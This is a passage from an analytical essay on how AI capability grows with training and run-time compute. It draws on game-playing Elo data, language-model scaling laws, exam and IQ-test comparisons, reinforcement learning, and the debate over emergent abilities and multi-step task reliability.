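and each OOM is worth $400\alpha$ Elo points. Neumann and Gros found that $\alpha$ is 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. That is 220 Elo per OOM, and doubling compute wins only 59% of the games. Their estimate for Jones's Hex data is 1.3, and they don't know why it is so much higher. It could be the game, or it could be that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

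More recent work extends this to single-player video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, rated their models by having each pair play the same levels and counting the higher score as a win. Trends from small training runs correctly predicted the ratings of runs with up to 100 times the compute. Raw scores were much less predictable. In one of the two games, Craftax, the best network size didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a neat law in every game.

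| Game | What changed | Elo per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | historical programs, with better methods over time | 242 |
| Go | historical programs, with better methods over time | 246 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | training compute | 220 |
| Starpilot | training compute | 241 |
| Craftax | training compute | 224 |
| Hex | training compute | 500 |
| Go (AlphaGo Zero) | hours 15 to 40 of one run | about 3,750 |

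All the values near 240 don't establish a general law, because an Elo point doesn't mean the same thing in every game. Beginners and champions may be 2,000 points apart in one game and 500 in another. These experiments didn't measure the spread among human players, so only the chess figure converts easily into SDs. If chess programs had gained 500 Elo per OOM, as Hex programs did, the slope would be 1.7 SDs per OOM.

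### Search during play

AlphaGo Zero is much weaker without search. Silver and colleagues rate it at 3,055 when it plays the move its network ranks highest, and at 5,185 with five seconds of search. The lower rating is slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

Braun (2026) measured the effect in more detail in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. Braun trained a chess network from scratch in two and a half days on hardware rented for $43, then varied how many positions it searched per move. The network's ratings come from matches against Stockfish.

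| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Early increases in search improve play much more than later ones. By the chess conversion above, going from 100 to 1,000 searches adds about 1.6 SDs, while the last tenfold increase adds less than 0.5.

Search can partly replace training. In Jones's Hex experiments, a model with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Search may also make improvements from training look bigger. In Braun's comparison, a small network was 176 Elo behind the larger one it had learned from when both made 25 searches per move, and 258 behind when both made 250. These were earlier networks with known weaknesses, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, the results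 fit Redwood Research's guess that the slope in Go would be closer to 1 SD per OOM without search during play.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has argued that the gap in intelligence between an average person and Einstein, which looks large to us, is tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that has slowly reached the average person's level might pass Einstein almost immediately. Scott Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that he found this convincing but was then troubled by Grace's evidence that programs in many fields had spent decades between the levels of mediocre and brilliant humans.

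Alexander considers several ways to reconcile the two. One, proposed by Grace, is that mutational load makes people vary widely in intelligence whether or not better brains are hard to design. Alexander thinks this leaves too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

Another explanation is that human brains are badly suited to chess. The brain handles difficult physics whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child who has a powerful gaming computer that runs only Minecraft and must build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak chess players may use very little of their brain's power, and strong players rather more. Driving counts against this explanation, because it should suit the brain well, yet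 in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

Programs may be far better than humans at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but struggled with ice and animals. Alexander finds it odd that the average would fall in the human range so often. A reader gave a good explanation, which is that people only hold human-versus-computer contests when both sides have a chance, so they don't hold them for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

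Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is wide. On a hypothetical scale where a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, an AI project that took five years to reach chimpanzee level could need another fifty or so to pass Einstein, even at a constant pace. This fits the records from games. But if humans evolved so far beyond other apes in such a short time, intelligence may still be easy to scale up.

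In the later experiments, neural networks playing Hex, Connect Four and Pentago also needed exponentially more compute for steady gains in Elo. These results suggest that programs with good intuition, like AlphaGo, don't generally escape this pattern. A different reader had blamed it on the old algorithms, because early chess programs tried every sequence of moves. If each side has 10 options, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million.

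The chess record is strong evidence against a narrow human range in chess, since crossing that range took at least seven orders of magnitude more compute. It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's larger claim, because the first complete chess program already played like a beginner and mice don't play at all, so there is no long stretch below human level to compare with the human range.

Some of the disagreement also comes from people looking at different measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that Elo can keep rising steadily while the share of games won against humans levels off. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo, a program that is even with the world champion scores 80% against the champion after one more tenfold increase, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. Someone who followed only these results would see the program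 go fairly quickly from losing to winning, and then barely improve.

### From games to general ability

A game-playing program can generate as much training data as its developer can pay for, always against an opponent of its own strength. This matters most for AlphaGo Zero, which improved most steeply. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert humans. The imitating network was better at first, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours. They argue that human data can cap a system's performance. Someone who wants to train an AI to run a company or plan a long experiment has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's five million practice games in three days.

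Games also have exact rules, which makes search powerful because a program can know what position each move leads to. A negotiator or a biologist can think ahead too, but the other party or the cells may not do what they expect, and then further search explores a mistaken model in more detail. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs and programming with good tests are closer to games.

Finally, a finished game has a clear result that the program can learn from. Braun saw this signal weaken in an earlier version of the chess system. To keep noisy positions from dominating the training data, that version skipped training on the ends of very long games, and it searched those positions less deeply. It became bad at finishing off won positions, so more games hit the length limit without a result, and the system had to fill in its own estimate of who was winning. At the worst point, more than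 a third of the new training positions had an estimated result, and the poor estimates made the network worse at finishing games. In most professional work, a clear final result is rare or takes years to arrive, so developers have to rely on estimates much more often. This probably makes capability rise less steeply with compute than it does in games.

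## Language models at increasing compute

Language models learn mostly from text and rarely get the clear win-or-loss signal that game-playing programs do. Most forecasts about professional work concern language models, so their results should count for more than those from chess or Go. Their prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Estimates of the corresponding gain on the human scale range from about 0.6 to almost 7 SDs per OOM, and the direct test results are mostly near the low end.

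### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, over and over again. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers have found that loss follows a formula known as a scaling law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, $L - E$, is the reducible loss. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a law of this kind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their fit gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.15 when developers split compute optimally between model size and training data, so each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the reducible loss. A reducible loss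 of 1 becomes 0.71 after one tenfold increase, 0.50 after two and 0.35 after three.

Developers rely on this regularity. According to Kaplan, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the formula contains no information about people, so calculating how quickly models improve relative to humans as compute increases also requires a relationship between loss and human ability.

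That second relationship is hard to guess because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text require difficult reasoning, and that a better model raises the probability it gives the right token in those places from 5% to 37%. Loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, but the average falls by only 0.02. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount. For comparison, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025.

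Nobody knows $E$ for real text either. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. Extrapolations depend heavily on the value chosen for $E$. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If $E$ is 0.3, getting from 0.91 to 0.7 with the same algorithms would take about 3.4 times as many OOMs as getting from 0.99 to 0.91. If $E$ is 0.65, it would take about 6.2 times as many.

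### Exams and contests

Estimating the slope requires a test that both models and people have taken. Redwood Research estimated it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using exams where the spread of human scores is known. It used a bell curve to convert each model's percentile into standard deviations (SDs) from the human average, then took the difference between the two models. Going from the 40th percentile to the 83rd, for example, is a gain of 1.2 SDs.

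The compute gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is less certain. Redwood Research cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and notes that OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for it. GPT-3.5 was therefore probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size and trained for about as long. Training a smaller model for that long isn't the best use of compute, so the gap in effective compute was probably somewhat more than tenfold. Redwood Research estimates it at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

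| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (SDs) | Slope if the gap is 1 OOM | Slope if the gap is 1.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The average gain is 1.2 SDs, which gives a slope of 0.8 to 1.2. However, exam takers are a selected group. Law school applicants, for example, differ less in ability than adults in general do, so one SD among them is a smaller difference. Redwood Research acknowledges that it mixes SDs from different populations, but doubts that this matters much compared with the other errors.

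The other comparison uses o1-preview, o1 and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 that write out long reasoning before they answer. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, each model was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research finds it plausible that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. The gaps between models also looked more equal in SDs than in rank. The overall estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM comes mainly from these two comparisons, and Redwood Research describes it as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

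### Estimates from 2026

These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the calculation with 2026 models whose training compute is public. The closest substitute is Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives whole IQ tests to models. It keeps some questions offline so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. On those questions, scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in early to mid 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew by one OOM a year, the slope was 1 to 1.3 SDs per OOM, close to Redwood Research's estimate.

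TrackingAI also tested two models of the same generation. Claude-5 Opus scored 130 and Claude-5 Sonnet 113, a gap of 1.1 SDs. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If price is proportional to model size, and Anthropic trained each model on data in proportion to its size, Opus took about $2.5^2$, or 6.25, times as much training compute. That is 0.8 OOMs, so the slope is 1.4 SDs per OOM. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have distilled both models from a larger one, which would probably make the slope too low.

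A much higher figure comes from the forum writer who proposed comparing the widths of questions in humans and in models. The writer's own rough estimate is 50 IQ points per OOM, or 3.3 SDs, with a range of 25 to 100 points (1.7 to 6.7 SDs). It has two inputs:

- On IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. For individual questions the width runs from 25 points to 70 or more.
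- AI systems usually take between 6 and 24 months to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, about a year on average. At one OOM a year, the typical width is therefore one OOM, with a range of half an OOM to two.

Combining the extremes would give anything from 12.5 to 140 points per OOM.

The human figure describes single questions, while the AI figure describes whole benchmarks. A benchmark includes easy and hard questions, so its curve is wider than the curve of any one question, which makes the estimated slope too low. Training on material that resembles popular benchmarks pushes the estimate up. One reader also objected that people rarely release a benchmark that models have already mastered, and that they choose the difficulty so that it won't be mastered too soon. The writer replied that the curves are symmetrical only when compute is on a logarithmic scale. That is a good reason to count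 compute in orders of magnitude, but it doesn't address the concern about width, because if models take a year to master a benchmark, that may partly reflect how long its designers wanted it to last.

At 50 points a year, a system that scored 90 in early 2024 should have passed 200 by the middle of 2026. The actual score was about 125. The writer attributes the shortfall to uneven skills and treats the TrackingAI figure as a lower bound. That could be right, because the example with algebra and spatial puzzles showed that a total score can make the slope look a third as steep as it is, and the two estimates differ by about that factor.

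If so, the right slope to use depends on the task. An employer who needs one system to do everything an accountant does has to wait until its weakest important skill is good enough, so the slope from whole tests is the better guide. The steeper slope for a single skill is more useful to someone who only needs proofs of theorems. Going from an IQ of 55 to 145, a range that covers nearly everyone, takes about 5 OOMs of compute at the whole-test slope of 17.5 points per OOM, and 1.8 OOMs at the single-skill slope of 50.

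### Separating compute from algorithms

Both estimates from 2026 assume that effective compute grows by one OOM a year. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores can test this. They assume that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F_m$ as follows:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The constant $k$ is the return to compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues took $k$ from the lines they had fitted within LLaMA generations, used it to calculate $b$ for every other model, and measured how fast $b$ rose among the best ones.

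| Family | $k$ | Capability gained per OOM of compute | Implied yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 units | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 units | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 units | 20-fold |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 units | 6-fold |

With the average $k$, better algorithms add about 0.30 units a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which leaves 0.25 for compute. A gain of 0.25 units would require compute to grow 4.5-fold a year, which agrees well with other estimates of four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. So algorithms contributed slightly more than half of the progress, and effective compute grew by about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year.

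Progress has also sped up. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90%. An improvement of 0.69 units a year implies that effective compute has been growing by 1.8 OOMs a year, so the slopes from 2026 should be lower. TrackingAI's 15 to 20 points a year become 8 to 11 points per OOM, or 0.6 to 0.7 SDs, and the forum writer's 50 points a year become 28 points per OOM, or 1.9 SDs.

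Ho and colleagues link their scale to task length, which gives another measure in human terms, though the scale has no human SDs. With unchanged algorithms, one OOM more compute lets a model complete tasks that take people about four times as long. The factor is 2.8 with the lowest $k$ in the table and 5.5 with the highest.

Comparing models from different families can badly distort estimates of how much capability improves with compute. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher models matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia with about a tenth of the compute, although Gopher came out two years earlier and its paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain the difference. Someone who compared a Pythia model with a Gopher model that used ten times the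 compute would count a difference of one order of magnitude, when the difference in effective compute is two. Their estimate of the slope of score against compute would be twice the true value.

The formula also doesn't account for the many algorithms that help more in larger training runs. Josephson (2025) tries to estimate the size of this effect in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but far less in small models. Josephson estimates that improvements that depend on scale, as the transformer does, account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That percentage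 is very rough because the test model was small and the estimate relies on published literature.

### Overestimated training compute

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, and that some of the models trained on less than $10^{26}$ FLOP advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each main GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly two OOMs larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue the trend. That puts GPT-4, from 2023, at around $10^{25}$ FLOP. Three years of large capability gains at Anthropic thus took less than one OOM more physical compute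 than GPT-4 in most of its models.

Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the same may not be true elsewhere. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses that Claude Mythos 5 took $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out because "most" allows exceptions. But outsiders have been wrong before. A note posted by Willison (2025) records Anthropic's correction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

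Errors like these can distort a slope a lot. Suppose a developer trains one model on $10^{25}$ FLOP and a successor on $5 \times 10^{25}$ with the same algorithms, and the successor is 2 SDs better. The true slope is 2.9. Someone who thinks the successor took $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP will calculate a slope of 0.9. Overestimating both models by the same factor doesn't change the slope, because it depends only on their ratio, and overestimating only the older one makes the slope too steep. Outsiders who extrapolate from the growth of past training runs will tend to be furthest off on the newest models, so they will probably usually calculate a slope that is too shallow.

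This problem doesn't affect Ho and colleagues' $k$, which comes from LLaMA models, whose compute Meta publishes. It does affect their estimate of algorithmic progress. Overestimating a model's compute tenfold lowers its estimated algorithmic quality by 0.39 units, which is more than a year's progress. Anthropic's disclosure therefore suggests that algorithms contributed more than half of the recent gains, at least in its own models, but not that one OOM of effective compute brings more ability than people thought.

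### Claims of diminishing returns

Each order of magnitude (OOM) increase requires adding ten times as much compute as the last, so returns per unit of compute have always diminished. The relevant claim here is that the gain per OOM is shrinking too.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) draws an S-shaped curve of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute. The curve levels off near 95%. On it, a model needs about $10^{25}$ FLOP to score 90%, which Shukla uses as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence. The slope at that point is about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. It falls to 3 by $10^{26}$ FLOP and to less than 1 beyond $10^{27}$. Shukla concludes that developers can't reach general intelligence by scale alone and will have to look for more efficient methods.

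But a percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast ability rises. Near the top of an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues use, if ability rises by $s$ units per OOM of compute, each OOM divides the remaining error by about $e^s$, and the gain from the next OOM shrinks by the same factor. Shukla finds that returns fall by a factor of about 3.6 per OOM, which is the decline that a steady rise in ability of 1.28 units per OOM would produce.

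The fit is also weak. Shukla anchored the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and the compute figure for Claude is an outside estimate. Shukla found that other types of curve agreed closely at high compute, but the alternatives named are also S-shaped, so they had to level off too. Shukla applies an exponent of 0.34 to compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues, where it comes from, it describes how loss falls with the number of parameters. The corresponding exponent for compute is the 0.15 given earlier.

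Shukla's advice to look for efficiency has held up better than the flattening curve. If most of the progress in 2026 came from algorithms, developers did what Shukla recommended. But the models kept improving quickly after their MMLU-Pro scores had little room left to rise, so the flattening was weak evidence about their ability.

Ho and colleagues' table contains better evidence for diminishing returns. LLaMA 3.1, the newest of the three families and the one with the largest models, gained only 0.28 units per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.41 and 0.46 for its predecessors. We would expect this pattern if returns fell at high compute. But Ho and colleagues don't know why the figure is low and trust it less than the other two. With four models per family, it could also be noise.

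OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. It scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, a respectable improvement on GPT-4's 1.60. An 18-fold increase in compute with no new algorithms would produce the same gain. Transformer reports that GPT-4.5 was still widely seen as a disappointment, and to many people it seemed to confirm that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. OpenAI's o1, which came out earlier and relied on reasoning instead of a larger base model, scores 2.28, so developers had already found a cheaper way to reach the same ability.

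AI companies were also short of chips. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and that a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, according to the publication Transformer. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A pause in compute growth like this makes progress level off over time, even if the gain from each tenfold increase in compute hasn't changed.

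The plateau ended in 2026. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining still works. However, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect comparisons with the earliest models.

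The acceleration, if real, is per year rather than per unit of compute, and its causes are disputed. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Both accounts are compatible with an unchanged scaling law. Testing for diminishing returns would require knowing how much compute each of these models used, which OpenAI hasn't published alongside their losses.

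### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for pretraining leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet differ little in pretraining loss, as do GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but the Claude models score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to IT之家. This index is an in-house version of Epoch AI's and uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. In *Epoch AI*, hugobowne warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch AI's public scores.

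Ho and colleagues' public scores allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of training. GPT-4o scores 1.77, o1 scores 2.28 and o3 scores 2.51. At the average $k$, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 equals that from a 21-fold increase in pretraining compute. The gain from o1 to o3, for which OpenAI used ten times the compute, equals that from about a fourfold increase in pretraining compute.

Redwood Research's figure of 1 SD per OOM for these models refers only to reinforcement learning compute. The slope for total compute could be very different, because reinforcement learning began as a small share of the total. For example, if it starts at 1%, pretraining stays the same, and every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 1 SD, then the first 1 SD gain requires only 9% more total compute.

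| Share of reinforcement learning before the increase | Growth in total training compute | Slope for total compute (SDs per OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold | 27 |
| 9% | 1.8-fold | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.5-fold | 1.3 |

A very small increase in total compute can therefore bring a large gain in ability, but only for about two orders of magnitude of scaling. According to the Hindustan Times, reinforcement learning and related techniques now use more than half of American firms' compute, so those firms are already around the last row of the table.

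This kind of temporary gain could explain some of the accelerations that people attribute to AIs doing AI research. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests the simplest explanation is that Anthropic started using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

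According to Boston 25 News, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the company's speed-up, much of which METR attributes to help from AI. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Better reinforcement learning methods could still be a cause, since they would raise effective compute without raising FLOP. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

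### Reasoning at run time

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. This compute is separate from training compute, since a user can pay for a longer chain of reasoning or more attempts without changing the model.

The effect of extra run-time compute is easiest to calculate for repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, the tries are independent, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. Ten tries raise the chance of success to almost 10%, and a hundred raise it to 63%. If the problem's difficulty curve is 50 IQ points wide, going from 1% to 10% is equivalent to gaining about 27 IQ points, or 1.8 SDs, from one OOM of run-time compute.

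That is more than most estimates for a tenfold increase in training compute, but the assumptions are generous. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are far from independent. Reliable checkers exist for computer-checked proofs and programs with good tests, but rarely for legal opinions or business plans. Without one, the user may be unable to pick out the right answer even if it is among a hundred attempts.

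Run-time compute also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-4o answered almost immediately, while o1 reasoned at length, so the gap between their scores combines the effects of training and of longer reasoning. If each new model uses more run-time compute and an analyst counts only training compute, the analyst will overestimate how much capability rises with training compute.

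## When a small gain in ability has large effects

Most direct tests of language models suggest that ability rises fairly gradually with effective compute, by around 1 standard deviation (SD) per order of magnitude (OOM). Practical results could still change abruptly, because people mostly pay for finished work rather than ability, and a small gain in ability can determine whether the work gets finished.

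### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 98% about 67%.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success if the system can redo each failed step once | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
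|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 67% | 99% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 69 steps |

Raising the chance of getting a step right from 90% to 98% cuts errors fivefold. If a person's chance rises from 10% to 90% over 3.3 SDs of ability, as on a typical IQ question, then going from 90% to 98% takes another 1.3 SDs. That requires about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute at a slope of 1.2 SDs per OOM, but little more than a doubling at a slope of 4.

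Adding steps to a task mostly delays success and makes the rise in success rate only slightly steeper. On the same curve, the success rate goes from 10% to 90% over 3.3 SDs for a single step, 2.4 for 20 steps and 2.3 for a thousand. The rise for the 20-step task begins about 3.3 SDs later than for a single step. Compounding is therefore a good explanation of why a system seems useless at long tasks for years, but a weaker one of a jump from failure to success within a tiny increase in compute.

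### Retries and checkable answers

The third column of the table assumes that the system notices its mistakes. With one retry per step, a system with 90% reliability does better than one with 98% reliability and no retries, so noticing mistakes can help more than making fewer of them.

Repeating the whole task also works if someone can recognise a correct result. At a 12% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. If an attempt costs $20, a finished task costs about $165 on average, far less than a professional who charges $2,000. Raising the chance to 67% lowers the cost to $30, but the customer was already using the system. Without a way to check results, the customer would have had little use for the weaker system and might suddenly find the stronger one worth buying. Being able to check results cheaply therefore makes AI useful earlier and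 the transition less abrupt.

For discoveries, a very low success rate can be enough. A 1% chance of proving an important conjecture is valuable if a computer can check the proof, because the conjecture only has to be proved once. But the checker has to be accurate. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and only 1% of the answers are right, then 83% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If 12% of the answers are right, about 27% of the accepted ones are wrong.

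### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some early language models seemed to acquire abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short sums, such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM, with the same basic design, later beat chance after training with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

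In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, its chance of getting all $L$ digits right is roughly $p^L$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct five-digit answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

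"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether the choice of scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. The same answers showed steady improvement as models grew when they were scored by the number of errors instead of being required to be perfect. Under the strict scoring, a larger set of test questions showed that small models scored slightly above chance, which a short test would have missed. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

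Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six emergent tasks was improving while the scores were still near chance. But they didn't think the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

A threshold can produce a jump there too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of scale $s$:

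$$z_s = a \log s + b$$

If a model passes whenever $z_s$ exceeds a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, however small $a$ is. A sudden pass is therefore not evidence of a steep slope.

Later studies found jumps that a change of scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two continuous measures, including the probability a model gives to the correct answer, on the exams MMLU and C-Eval. Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the metric used to screen for jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below its cut-off. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*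 (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, which suggests that the model had reorganised internally.

Scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. The remaining jumps are weak evidence that ability rises steeply with compute near human level. Most of them start from chance performance, far below any professional, and an abrupt change at a certain loss may be spread over a wide range of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The jumps are better evidence that forecasters can fail to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

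### Jumps that matter whatever the metric

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any scale of AI capability has equal steps. If so, there may be no general answer to whether an ability "really" jumped. But for a user, the value of the finished work is a natural scale, and some jumps are real on that scale, since a partly correct sum is no use to someone who needs the correct one.

A small gain in reliability can have a large effect when mistakes are costly. If a correct job earns $100 and a mistake costs $1,000, a system with 90% reliability loses $10 per job on average, and one with 98% reliability earns $78. The system becomes worth using at about 91%. Another jump comes when a system no longer needs a person standing by. A help desk whose software handles 95% of night calls still has to pay someone to take the rest.

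Some techniques also work only above a certain level of ability. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which teaching models to follow instructions harmed the performance of those trained with $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP or less and improved that of models trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP. This threshold wasn't fixed, because other researchers soon got the same behavior from smaller models of a different design.

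Across an economy, the jumps mostly average out. Suppose tasks range from 1 to 1,000 steps, with equal numbers between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, and 100 and 1,000. If reliability per step rises from 90% to 98%, the share of tasks that a system can complete at least half the time rises from 27% to 51%. That is a big change, but smaller than the one seen by the customer with the 20-step task. A jump across the economy would require many tasks to share a threshold, for instance because they all depend on one missing skill.

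### The length of tasks that models can complete

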